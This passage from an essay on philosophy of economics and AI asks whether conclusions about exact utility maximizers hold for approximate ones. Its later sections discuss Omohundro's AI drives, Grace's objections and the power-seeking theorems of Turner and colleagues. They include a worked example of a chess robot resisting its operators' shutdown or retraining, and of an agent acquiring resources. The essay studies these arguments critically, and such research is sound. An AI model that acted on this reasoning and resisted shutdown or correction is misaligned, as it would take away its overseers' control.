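The argument continues for any number of messages. When the fair is on, the computers send an average of 100 messages before one is lost. Both bakers then know that the fair is on, and each knows that the other knows, dozens of layers deep, but neither goes. If the fair were common knowledge, both could go and earn 2. The bakers would still stay at home even if only one message in a million were lost. If we measure closeness to common knowledge by the reliability of the messages or by the number of layers, continuity at the ideal fails.

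This conclusion is itself sensitive to small failures in reasoning. To decide to stay at home after 50 messages, Carl has to work through about 50 steps of reasoning and trust Ruth to have done the same. If he gives up after three steps and goes, and Ruth is at least two-thirds sure he will, she should go too.

### Common belief

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a different measure of closeness that replaces knowledge with belief at some high probability p. An event is common p-belief if all the players believe it with probability at least p, all believe with probability at least p that they all do, and so on without end.

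Monderer and Samet found a simpler test for common p-belief, which sounds as hard to check as common knowledge. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

A radio announcement can be such an event. Suppose a radio station announces the fair whenever it is on, and each baker has an independent 99 percent chance of hearing the announcement. A baker who hears it knows that the fair is on and is 99 percent sure that the other heard it too. So when both have heard it, it is common 0.99-belief that the fair is on. Since 99 percent is more than two-thirds, it is an equilibrium for each baker to go after hearing the announcement, and both will go about 98 percent of the time when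 the fair is on. Neither baker knows that the other knows about the fair, so they have fewer layers of mutual knowledge than two emails would have given them. But their belief stays at 99 percent in every layer, whereas the emails always leave one baker less than half sure that the other received the last message.

As the radio becomes more reliable, the bakers can come as close as we like to the coordination that common knowledge would allow. Monderer and Samet proved general results of this kind, and Morris's *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (1999) gives a version for games like this one. It also shows that a baker can rationally go only if she is at least two-thirds sure that the fair is common belief at a probability of two-thirds.

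Morris points out that better information can make coordination harder. Suppose the fair takes place 99 percent of the time. If neither baker ever hears anything, both can go every week and earn an average of 1.94. Now suppose they have the email system, which again loses one message in 100. If Carl receives nothing, the chance that the fair is on is slightly under half, so he stays at home. The earlier argument then applies, and neither baker ever goes.

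Common belief can also give an error bound. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people begin with the same probabilities, and their current estimates of a quantity are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Morris shows that if the estimates are only common p-belief, and the quantity lies between 0 and 1, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p), and cites a later result that lowers this bound to 1 − p, or 0.01 when p is 0.99.

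The exact definition matters, however. Morris compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief, in which Ruth believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that Carl believes it with probability at least p, and so on, and the same holds starting with Carl. The two definitions are equivalent when p is 1. Below 1 they can differ, because someone can be nearly certain of each of many statements and still doubt that all of them are true. Morris constructs an example in which a fact is almost always iterated belief at 0.999 but never common belief even at 0.501. The example uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ possible states of the world.

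### The order of limits

The enormous number of states matters, because Morris also proves that the two definitions can't differ so much when there are few. With n possible states, iterated belief at p guarantees common belief at 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p). For this bound to guarantee common belief at about 0.9, the bakers need iterated belief at 0.9999 if there are 10 states, and at 0.9999999 if there are 20. For any fixed number of states, some p below 1 is high enough, but no p below 1 is high enough for every number of states.

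The repeated dilemma has the same structure. If neither baker chooses at random, a baker who cooperates in the last round in which either does could gain at least 1 by defecting from that round on. So if both would act on a total gain of 1, they must defect in every round, but if both would overlook a gain of 2, they can cooperate throughout.

| Rounds | Constant defection is certain if both overlook less than | Constant cooperation is possible if both overlook |
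|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 per round | 0.2 per round |
| 100 | 0.01 per round | 0.02 per round |
| 1,000 | 0.001 per round | 0.002 per round |

For a fixed number of rounds, the bakers defect throughout if they are close enough to fully rational, as the standard theory predicts. But however small their tolerance per round, they can cooperate throughout if the game is long enough. The prediction therefore depends on whether we first shrink the tolerance or lengthen the game. Mailath and his co-authors prove that in any finite game, a small enough tolerance leaves only equilibria that exact maximizers could play, as long as nobody chooses at random. They explain that Radner sustained cooperation as the tolerance shrank only by also making the game longer.

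The effect of a small doubt about the opponent also depends on the length of the game. If the length is fixed, behaviour approaches constant defection as the probability that the opponent plays tit-for-tat approaches zero, because a limit of equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game. But for any fixed positive probability, players cooperate in most rounds if the game is long enough.

Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, found a similar condition for players who learn from data. In one of her examples, two governors use the same case counts to estimate how fast a disease is spreading, but may analyse them differently. A strict lockdown works only if both impose it. If the range of methods they might use is too wide, a prediction that would hold with unlimited data can remain unreliable however much data they have, because some method will always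 need more to get close to the truth. The prediction becomes reliable with enough data if there is a limit on how slow any of the methods can be.

So Simon's principle holds as a claim about continuity in any one finite game, provided we choose the right measure of closeness. It is less useful in practice. People who would ignore a gain of one cent per round are nearly rational by most standards, but in a 100-round game with payoffs in dollars, that is enough to make the standard prediction uncertain. Doubling the number of rounds halves the tolerance, so the requirement tightens more slowly than in the logistic map, where each extra year doubled the accuracy a forecaster needed.

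The requirement doesn't tighten if we measure the tolerance in total instead of per round, since the critical amounts are then 1 and 2 however long the game is. The total is the better measure if the bakers' only lapse is that they may not bother to think about how the game ends, because they lose the same amount from that in a long game as in a short one. If they make small mistakes in every round, their total loss grows with the length of the game, and the economist can't assume that it will stay below 1. She therefore has to know what kind of mistake the bakers make, as well as how much they lose by it, to choose between the measures.

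## Whether closeness can be judged before the predictions are tested

To find out what kind of mistakes the bakers make, an economist would have to study the bakers. Simon thought this could show her whether a theory was close enough to the truth to rely on. Friedman's argument that it could not has three steps:

1. Whether an assumption is close enough to the truth depends on the purpose of the theory.
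2. That purpose is accurate prediction, and we can find out whether a theory predicts accurately only by comparing its predictions with what happens.
3. We can therefore find out whether an assumption is close enough only by comparing the theory's predictions with what happens.

### What the argument leaves out

Friedman was right that closeness depends on purpose, as his cigarette example shows. He also gave two standards for deciding whether a theory works well enough. A theory should be as accurate as a rival that is just as good in other ways. If a more accurate theory costs more to use, we have to weigh the extra accuracy against the extra cost.

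We can judge whether an assumption is close enough to the truth before testing its predictions. The answer depends on the problem the assumption is applied to, but we can assess both the assumption and the problem in advance.

Hausman's used-car comparison counts against the second step, because a test of predictions, like a test drive, covers only a sample. He adds that we need theories to guide us where we don't yet know whether their predictions are right.

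Suppose a government plans its first tax on bread, at $1 a loaf, in a town with nine of Cournot's bakers. A loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $2. One economist assumes, as before, that demand follows a straight line, so each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by the same number of loaves. Another assumes that demand has a constant elasticity, so each extra 1 percent on the price reduces sales by about 0.22 percent. Both theories give today's price and sales correctly, and both give nearly the same change in sales for a very small change in price. But the first economist predicts that the tax will raise the price to $2.90, and the second predicts $4.

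They differ because the bakers' markup, as a share of the price, is 1/(9 × the elasticity of demand). With a constant elasticity of 2/9, the markup is always half the price, so the price doubles when the tax raises the cost of a loaf from $1 to $2. With straight-line demand, customers become more sensitive as the price rises, so the bakers have to accept a smaller markup.

If bread has always cost about $2, the two theories have practically the same record, so the economists can't use Friedman's test to choose between them until the tax is in force. They could learn more now by finding out how much bread people buy in similar towns where it costs $3 or $4. Friedman might reply that this only tests another prediction, since each theory implies something about sales at $4. But he would then be granting what Simon needed, that the economists can run this test before the tax.

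Friedman allowed that success in explaining one class of phenomena gives us more confidence about another. He wrote that the amount of added confidence depends on how closely related we judge the two classes to be. But we can't tell from a list of past successes which cases are closely related, as his own contrast between the cigarette tax and the wartime price controls shows.

Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, argues that we need to examine assumptions even after testing the predictions, because they affect how strong the test's evidence is. Suppose an economist predicts that the bread tax will raise the price by 90 cents if the price of flour stays the same. Melitz calls the condition about flour an auxiliary assumption, because the economist needs it to derive a prediction from her hypothesis. If flour became more expensive that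 month, a rise of 90 cents is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, and any other rise is weaker evidence against it.

Profit maximization is usually what Melitz calls a generative assumption, meaning that economists derive the hypothesis itself from it. He argues that if such an assumption is false, a successful prediction confirms the hypothesis less than it otherwise would. So an economist who ignores evidence about whether managers maximize profits may trust a theory too much when its predictions succeed.

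Melitz notes that Friedman was careful to call the realism of assumptions "largely" irrelevant, but thinks the qualifications play little part in Friedman's essay. Melitz preferred the advice that defenders of economic theory gave between about 1880 and 1920, to check that a theory's main assumptions were reasonably near the facts before applying it in practice. Economists still seem to care whether assumptions are near the facts. Lehtinen notes in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics* that they spend considerable time at conferences defending their own assumptions and challenging other people's, which is hard to explain if only predictions matter.

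### False assumptions that predict well

The best evidence for Friedman comes from theories whose assumptions are badly wrong and whose predictions are good anyway. One of the clearest examples is naive Bayes, a method that computers use to sort cases into classes, such as emails into spam and genuine mail. It scores each class by multiplying

P(class) × P(feature 1 | class) × P(feature 2 | class) × …

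and chooses the class with the highest score. Here P(feature 1 | class) is the share of cases in the class that have the first feature. Multiplying these shares is correct if the features are independent within each class, so that knowing one tells us nothing more about the others. This is often false, since spam that contains the word "free" is more likely than other spam to contain "prize". Yet naive Bayes frequently competes well with other methods, as *Federated Learning with Discriminative Naive Bayes Classifier* (2025) notes.

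Suppose half of all emails are spam. The word "free" appears in 40 percent of spam and 10 percent of genuine mail, and "prize" appears in exactly the same messages as "free". An email with both words is then four times as likely to be spam as genuine, so the probability of spam is 80 percent. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and calculates that spam is 16 times as likely, which gives a probability of 94 percent. That is too high, but both probabilities are above 50 percent, so the email is classified as spam either way.

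*Bayes and Naive Bayes Classifier* (2014) explains that naive Bayes classifies a case correctly as long as the correct class gets the highest probability, even if that probability is grossly inaccurate. Domingos and Pazzani had based their analysis in *Beyond Independence* (1996) on this distinction between classifying a case and estimating a probability. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (1997), they showed that naive Bayes can make the best possible classifications even when the features are very far from independent. For example, it is optimal when a case belongs to a class only if it has every feature on some list.

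Suppose a plant flowers only if it gets both sun and water. Half the plants get sun and half get water, independently. Among the plants that don't flower, none that get sun also get water, so sun and water are strongly related within that class. Naive Bayes gives a plant with both only a 75 percent chance of flowering, though it is certain to flower. It gives every other plant no chance, so it still classifies every plant correctly.

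Domingos and Pazzani also found that detecting which features depend on one another is not necessarily the best way to improve the method. This supports Friedman against critics who want to start by correcting the most obviously false assumption.

But we can work out before testing the method that falsely assuming independence will do more harm to the probabilities than to the ranking, and that the ranking is safest when one class is much more probable than the others. Suppose the email also contains the word "meeting", which is ten times as common in genuine mail as in spam and is unrelated to the other two words. The true probability of spam falls to 29 percent, but naive Bayes gives 62 percent and puts the email in the wrong folder, even though the features are just as dependent as before. So, as with air pressure, we need to know both how far the assumption is from the truth and how much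 error this particular prediction can tolerate.

When the words in emails are far from independent, it is hard to know before testing whether naive Bayes will still classify every email correctly. *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014) warns that strong violations of independence can make the method perform very poorly and recommends, as Friedman does, comparing it with other methods on the data in question.

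A second example comes from early expert systems, programs that applied rules to evidence as a human expert might. In *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance* (posted online in 2013 but written earlier), Wise compared several methods for combining two pieces of uncertain evidence about one conclusion. The method used in PROSPECTOR, a system for judging whether a site was likely to contain ore, assumed that the two pieces of evidence were independent once we know whether the conclusion is true. A simpler method assumed that they were independent overall, which is usually false of good evidence, since two signs of ore tend to occur together.

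Wise tuned each method to be as accurate as possible on each problem. A score of 1 meant perfect answers, 0 meant answers as accurate as a linear regression's, and −1 meant ignoring the evidence.

| Problems | Simple independence, average score | PROSPECTOR's method, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 109 drawn at random | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Drawn to fit PROSPECTOR's assumptions exactly | 0.90 | 0.52 |

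PROSPECTOR's method had a larger error than the simpler method even when its own assumptions were true and the simpler method's were false. Wise explains that PROSPECTOR's method only approximated what followed from its assumptions. If a geologist was 75 percent sure that a sample contained copper, it used a rule of thumb to interpolate between the answers for a sample with copper and one without. The simpler method calculated exactly what its false assumption implied.

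Wise's result is consistent with Simon's principle, which is about conclusions that follow from the assumptions. It shows that checking the assumptions isn't enough if someone has taken shortcuts in the derivation, as economists often must. It gives weaker support for ignoring assumptions in new conditions, because Wise tuned both methods using the correct answers. The result therefore shows how well a false model can fit when those answers are already known. Wise also tested only small problems, with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion.

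### Estimating the error in advance

The most reliable way to judge closeness in advance is to use a more general theory to calculate the error, as a physicist can for a falling ball. Friedman did not object to this, and he complained that the emphasis on realism had led economists to neglect the limits within which their theories hold. But economists rarely have such a theory, and even Chetty had to assume how much utility people were willing to lose.

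Without a general theory, an economist can replace one idealization at a time with something more realistic and see how the prediction changes. The philosopher of science Ronald Laymon argued in the 1980s that this can test a theory even if all its idealizations are false. If the theory is right, more realistic assumptions should give better predictions. If they don't, the theory itself is probably wrong, rather than just its simplifications. The test requires some results to compare with the predictions, and a correct theory can fail it if two errors had been cancelling each other out and only one is corrected.

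Even before the predictions are tested, the economist can see how much each correction changes them. She can't always conclude from a small change that the idealization is harmless, as the bread tax shows. The table gives the predicted rise in price after a tax of $1 a loaf.

| | Infinitely many bakers | Nine bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line demand | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Constant elasticity of 2/9 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

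An economist might assume infinitely many bakers and straight-line demand. Changing only the number of bakers moves her prediction by 10 cents, and changing only the demand curve doesn't move it. Each assumption looks harmless on its own, but changing both together moves the prediction by a dollar. She would therefore have to test combinations too, and with 20 doubtful assumptions there are more than a million.

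In robustness analysis, modelers look instead for a conclusion that follows from several models with different false assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins, who proposed it in 1966 for models of populations, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". All four versions of the bread model imply that the tax will raise the price, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the number of bakers or on which of the two demand curves is right. Only one version implies that the price will rise by less than the tax, so relying on that conclusion requires evidence for that version's assumptions.

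Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2010 that when economists vary their models, they are often doing robustness analysis. On their account, this helps show whether a result comes from the mechanism the models share or from a false assumption made in one of them to keep the mathematics manageable. It can therefore give economists more confidence in a result without new data.

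But the models may share an error. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised this objection to Levins in 1993, arguing that if every model is false, their agreement doesn't guarantee that their common conclusion is true. All four versions of the bread model assume that the bakers can change their output freely. If the ovens are already full, and would still be worth filling after the tax, the bakers sell the same number of loaves at the same price and pay the whole tax out of their profits. Finding this error means checking whether real bakeries have spare ovens, since any further models that assume they do would share it.

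Sensitivity analysis measures how far a prediction could move if an assumption were wrong by a given amount. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2019) developed a way to do this for a kind of assumption that economists often make for convenience. For example, an economist studying which firms enter a market can't observe everything that affects their profits. She assumes that the unobserved part follows a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, but often can't tell from her data whether it does.

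Christensen and Connault consider all the distributions within a chosen distance of the assumed one. They keep those that still let the model reproduce the observed behaviour, then find the highest and lowest predictions they give. Like the two theories of the bread tax, these versions of the model all fit the existing observations equally well.

They illustrate the method with invented data about two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. In the markets they focus on, exactly one firm enters (a monopoly) 75 percent of the time. If the unobserved profits follow independent bell curves, the model predicts that a tax of 1.5 units of profit will cut the frequency of monopoly to 14.3 percent.

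| Distributions allowed | Predicted frequency of monopoly after the tax |
|---|---|
| Independent bell curves only | 14.3% |
| Within a distance of 0.2 | 0 to about 32% |
| Any distance | 0 to 37.9% |

A distance of 0.2 is equivalent to shifting one firm's average profit by about 0.6 units, which is not an extreme departure. The figure of 14.3 percent therefore depends heavily on the bell curves, but the conclusion that monopoly will become at most about half as common does not. Christensen and Connault also tried a quicker method, which calculates the effect of a tiny departure and extrapolates from it. It was accurate only for very small distances, so an economist using it could badly misjudge the effect of a larger error.

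The published version, Christensen and Connault (2023), applies the method to empirical models. It still relaxes only the assumption about the distribution, so it keeps the model's equilibrium conditions. If the two firms aren't in equilibrium, the true frequency could lie outside even the widest range. Unless the widest range is narrow enough for her purpose, the economist also has to decide what distance is plausible, and her data may not help her.

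### When to trust the record and when to inspect

Friedman is right about predictions that people make repeatedly in similar conditions. Someone who runs a spam filter can check thousands of its decisions and will learn more from them than from measuring how far the words are from being independent. He is also right that a false assumption, even a very false one, is not by itself a reason to expect bad predictions.

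Simon is right about the first bread tax. When conditions are new, or when several theories fit the past equally well, an economist can't tell from the record which prediction to use. She can decide before the tax is imposed by using evidence about the customers and the ovens, if she knows how those facts affect the price. She will usually know this from theories that have predicted well elsewhere, so she also needs Friedman's kind of evidence.

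Sometimes an economist has neither a relevant record nor a tested account of how errors in her assumptions affect her prediction. If she then inspects the firms, she may learn that an assumption is false but not whether the error matters. She can still report the range of predictions her evidence allows, which may be precise enough for a government that wants to know whether a tax will make monopoly rarer.

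## What results about exact maximizers say about approximate ones in AI

Some well-known arguments about advanced AI assume that a system maximizes expected utility and derive what it will do, such as acquiring resources or preventing its operators from switching it off. No real system maximizes expected utility exactly, because outside small problems that takes more computation than any machine can do. Anyone applying these arguments to real systems therefore needs a reason to think that the conclusions also hold for systems that maximize expected utility only approximately.

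### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His main example, which he developed further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win while it is off, so if it maximizes its expected wins, it will try to stay on. It will also try to get money and computing power, since both would help it win. And it will resist a programmer who wants it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

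In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro argued that advanced systems would become more like maximizers by improving themselves, even if the first ones weren't maximizers. Suppose a system would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on irrationalities that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove all its irrationalities, if that didn't take too many resources. By 2013 he expected a powerful enough system to "closely approximate the optimal rational behavior for its level of resources".

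This is a reason to expect approximate maximizers. But Omohundro derived the drives by asking what a rational system would do, so he also relied on something like Simon's principle to extend his conclusions from exact maximizers to approximate ones.

### Grace's objection

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) agreed that a utility maximizer would quickly take an interest in controlling everything, at least for many utility functions. She doubted that the same follows for systems that only approximate one, because a system can push towards a goal in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to pursue it. Grace called such systems pseudo-agents, and pointed out that every real system with goals, including humans, is at best a pseudo-agent.

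She was most interested in weak pseudo-agents, which make some result much more likely while behaving even less like maximizers than people do. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It may tidy very reliably, but it doesn't search for new ways to get a tidy house, so there is no reason to expect it to resist its owner or buy up cleaning companies. It also has no tendency to become more coherent, unless some of its rules happen to make it examine and change itself.

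Even a system that tries to correct itself may not get closer to maximizing anything. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to that of pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace thought such failures were probably rarer than successful corrections, and she wasn't sure how well the example represents real systems.

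She also questioned whether companies would want to build anything close to a maximizer. If maximizers are as hard to use safely as Omohundro's argument implies, buyers have a reason to prefer something weaker. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Even a maximizer has little reason to accumulate power unless it has a long-term goal. For example, a chess player who cares only about her current timed game shouldn't spend that time earning money for better lessons.

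Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's counterarguments or that they disappear when the argument for risk is put slightly differently. One way to change the argument is to drop utility maximization. A system that can make and carry out long plans in unfamiliar situations may work out that a shutdown would ruin its plan, even if its preferences about fruit are circular. Another reply is that weak pseudo-agents could be common and harmless, but this would not matter much if somebody also built a more strongly agentic system. Grace herself thinks that humans are enough like utility maximizers to be alarming.

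These replies seem right, but if we accept them, the evidence that a system is dangerous would have to come from what it can plan and what it tends to pursue. Theorems about maximizers would then add little.

### The chess robot's shortfall

If a system nearly maximizes a known utility function, we can use the earlier bound on wrong choices, s/m, where s is the expected shortfall and m is the margin.

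Suppose the chess robot gets one unit of utility for each future win, and would win 10,000 more games if it ran without interruption. In any one decision, the option it chooses yields at most 100 fewer expected wins than the best option. The operators want to turn it off, and it can comply or resist.

| Situation | Expected wins if it resists | Expected wins if it complies | What the bound guarantees |
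|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown, and resisting works half the time | 5,000 | 0 | It complies at most 2% of the time |
| Overnight shutdown, and resisting always works | 10,000 | 9,990 | Nothing |
| A week of repairs, and the operators scrap it if resistance fails, which happens half the time | 5,000 | 9,900 | It resists at most about 2% of the time |

An exact maximizer would resist in the first two situations and comply in the third. The near-maximizer almost certainly does the same in the first and third, where the margins are 5,000 and 4,900 games. In the second it would gain only 10 games by resisting, so it may do either. Omohundro's prediction therefore still holds for a robot that falls slightly short of maximizing, provided the robot has a lot to lose and a fair chance of success. The robot should comply when it can expect to do much worse by resisting.

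The margin also depends on what else the robot values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI system may desire power without desiring it strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as a state may seek power and still care a little about people in other states. Suppose our robot also values obeying its operators as much as winning 4,950 games. An exact maximizer would still resist a permanent shutdown, but its margin would be only 50 games, and we could not use the bound to predict whether the near-maximizer would resist.

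A low average shortfall over many decisions doesn't guarantee a low shortfall in the decision about shutdown. Complying with a permanent shutdown would raise the robot's average shortfall over 10,000 decisions by only half a game, and the ordinary decisions that engineers measure may not include a shutdown.

We can restate Grace's objection in terms of shortfall. A robot made of if-then rules might play almost perfect chess and then let its operators scrap it. Its shortfall would be very small if its utility were winning the current game, but 5,000 if its utility were the total number of games it ever wins. Its excellent play is evidence only that it is close to maximizing the first utility.

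If we know nothing about the utility function, we can't use the bound to predict what the system will do. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, for example one that assigns 1 to exactly that behavior and 0 to everything else. A robot that complies has no shortfall under a utility function that rewards compliance. So we can't predict anything from the claim that a system nearly maximizes some utility function until someone specifies which functions are plausible.

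A system may also be far from maximizing any plausible function. Suppose the robot trades games for money in the morning and money for games in the afternoon, and ends each day with less of both. It then has a shortfall on every function that increases with both games and money. The bound still holds, but it rules nothing out if the shortfall is larger than the margins we care about.

### Counting over reward functions

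When we don't know a system's utility function, we can ask which behavior would be optimal for most of the functions it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

The results are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the training of AI systems by reward. These have finitely many states and actions, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

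They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, on average over a range of reward functions. If d is the discount factor, meaning that reward at each step counts d times as much as reward one step earlier, then

power(s) = ((1 − d)/d) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, which the agent can no longer control, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent gets from s onwards. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move freely between two states, each has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random rewards.

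"Most" has a special meaning in these theorems. Reshuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a list of versions of that function. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many versions support it as go against it. For example, a simplified game of Pac-Man might have three possible endings, in which the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in only two of the six possible orders.

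The general result is about agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. For any given state, most reward functions make it best for such an agent to end up elsewhere, if it can stay in another state. Since the agent cannot leave a shutdown state, it then has to avoid being shut down.

The theorem doesn't otherwise distinguish shutdown from other states. Turner and colleagues note that it also implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at the exact centre of a room. The result also depends on how we divide the world into states, much like Miller's problem about the choice of words. If we count deaths from three different ghosts as three endings with separate rewards, there are three deaths and two fruits, and death is best for 60 percent of the reshuffled reward functions.

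Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only exactly optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with certain symmetries. The theorems weight all the reshuffled reward functions equally, although designers try to choose good ones. An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions, and in one of their examples it is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen ones. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense means taking it away from others.

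Another of their examples shows how an agent with limited abilities can differ from an optimal one. Going left gives the agent a choice of two final states, both easy to reach. Going right gives it three, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. If the final rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, either agent can expect 2/3 on the left. On the right, an optimal agent can expect 3/4, but an agent that can't find the rare actions can expect only 1/2. Each agent can expect more on the side where it can reach more final states, which is the right for the optimal agent and the left for the limited one.

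### Decision rules that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that decision-makers are optimal. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under five decision rules when the three endings are again worth 10, 5 and 0.

| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
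| Choose the best ending | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choose the worst ending | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann rule | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pick any ending at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The Boltzmann rule chooses an option with utility u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where T is the amount of noise. The table uses T = 1. The fourth rule is a form of satisficing.

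Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if changing its settings, such as the utilities it works with, can change which set of outcomes it chooses from. Suppose that in a game such as Pac-Man, for every setting that makes the rule favour death, there are n others that make it favour survival, and no setting is counted twice. It follows by counting that at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. In Pac-Man n is 2, because we can swap the utility of death with that of either fruit.

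The last column of the table follows from the same symmetry, though it isn't in their paper. All five rules treat the endings alike except for their utilities, so over all the reshuffles each leads to death a third of the time, whether the agent maximizes its utility, minimizes it or ignores it.

This makes the theorem very general, and it also means the theorem isn't an instance of Simon's principle. Under that principle, a system close to a maximizer would behave much as a maximizer does. Here, rules that are nowhere near maximization have the same tendency, because more of the possible outcomes involve survival. A system following any of these rules can bring about whichever ending the rule selects. Picking an ending at random is quite different from pressing buttons at random, which would soon get Pac-Man killed.

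Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. An early learning method called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can train it to go elsewhere. A later method, Go-Explore, can find its way around the level, so it is much easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

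What the rule chooses between also matters. Suppose only one of the player's five moves avoids death. A rule that chooses by a reward attached to each move will pick one of the four deadly moves for most rewards. But a rule that chooses by where the player ends up much later will usually pick the safe move, since a living player can reach far more later outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli's one claim about continuity is a conjecture. If a sequence of decision rules approaches a rule with such a tendency, they expect the rules in the sequence to have it too from some point on, under "rather mild conditions". The conditions would have to exclude ties. For example, the satisficer in the table is equally likely to live or die in four of the six orders. If it instead chose death with a probability of 0.501 in those four, the rule would be almost the same, but it would favour death in four of the six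 orders. Near-ties cause a similar problem for a maximizer with a slight bias towards death because, however small the bias, some utilities differ by less.

### What critics say about the theorems

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what standard decision theory implies about an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. But he found no general bias towards the other things the philosopher Nick Bostrom had expected, such as acquiring resources and improving oneself. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

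One objection is that Gallow compared the wrong things. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans and nine of them begin with buying tools. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, no plan is favoured, yet there is a 90 percent chance that the agent should start by buying tools. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow told critics that his account of rationality was just expected utility theory, and that any objection should be to how he assigned probabilities to desires. He asked what other probabilities he should use. That question is a fair challenge to both sides, because nobody expects engineers or training methods to pick goals at random. Gallow also said he had no idea which of the biases would outweigh the others in a particular decision.

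Even his second bias is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds important truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but also finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. For instance, a large budget may be more useful for one goal and access to many computer networks for another. If we don't know the agent's goal, we can't say which option gives it more power, so we can't use the theory to predict its choice.

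*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes Gallow's distinction between two theses. The first is that power would be useful for achieving most of the relevant goals. The second adds that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The theorems support versions of the first thesis. To establish the second for a system that only roughly maximizes reward, we would also need to know how much better power is for its goals, which a count of reward functions doesn't show. For example, death might be the worse ending for two-thirds of the functions, but by so little that a near-maximizer could ignore the difference.

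### How errors add up over time

A system that acts over a long period makes many choices, and small losses can accumulate. Suppose that no single choice costs it more than e, assuming that it acts optimally from then on. With a discount factor of d, its total loss is at most

e + de + d²e + … = e/(1 − d)

A loss of 0.01 per step at d = 0.99 can therefore total 1. Such an agent never takes a single step that loses 0.5, but it may reach much the same result gradually. If the chess robot would lose 0.01 by giving up one of its 50 computers and 0.5 by giving up all of them, it would never give them all up at once, but it might give them up one at a time.

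An agent may also choose perfectly according to a slightly inaccurate model of the world. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh dealt with this case in work published in 2002 on how quickly an agent can learn to act well. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model is wrong about each reward by at most r, and that it is wrong about the probability of any event at the next step by at most q. In a common version of their result, which is now called the simulation lemma, the model's estimate of any policy's total reward is off by at most

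r/(1 − d) + dq/(1 − d)²

An agent that follows the policy its model ranks best loses at most twice this amount. Suppose the model gets the rewards right and q is 0.001. At d = 0.99, its estimates are off by at most 9.9, where the largest possible total is 100. The actual error can come close to this limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step but has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of breaking down for good, and its model leaves out that chance. The model gives a total of 100, while the true figure is about 91.

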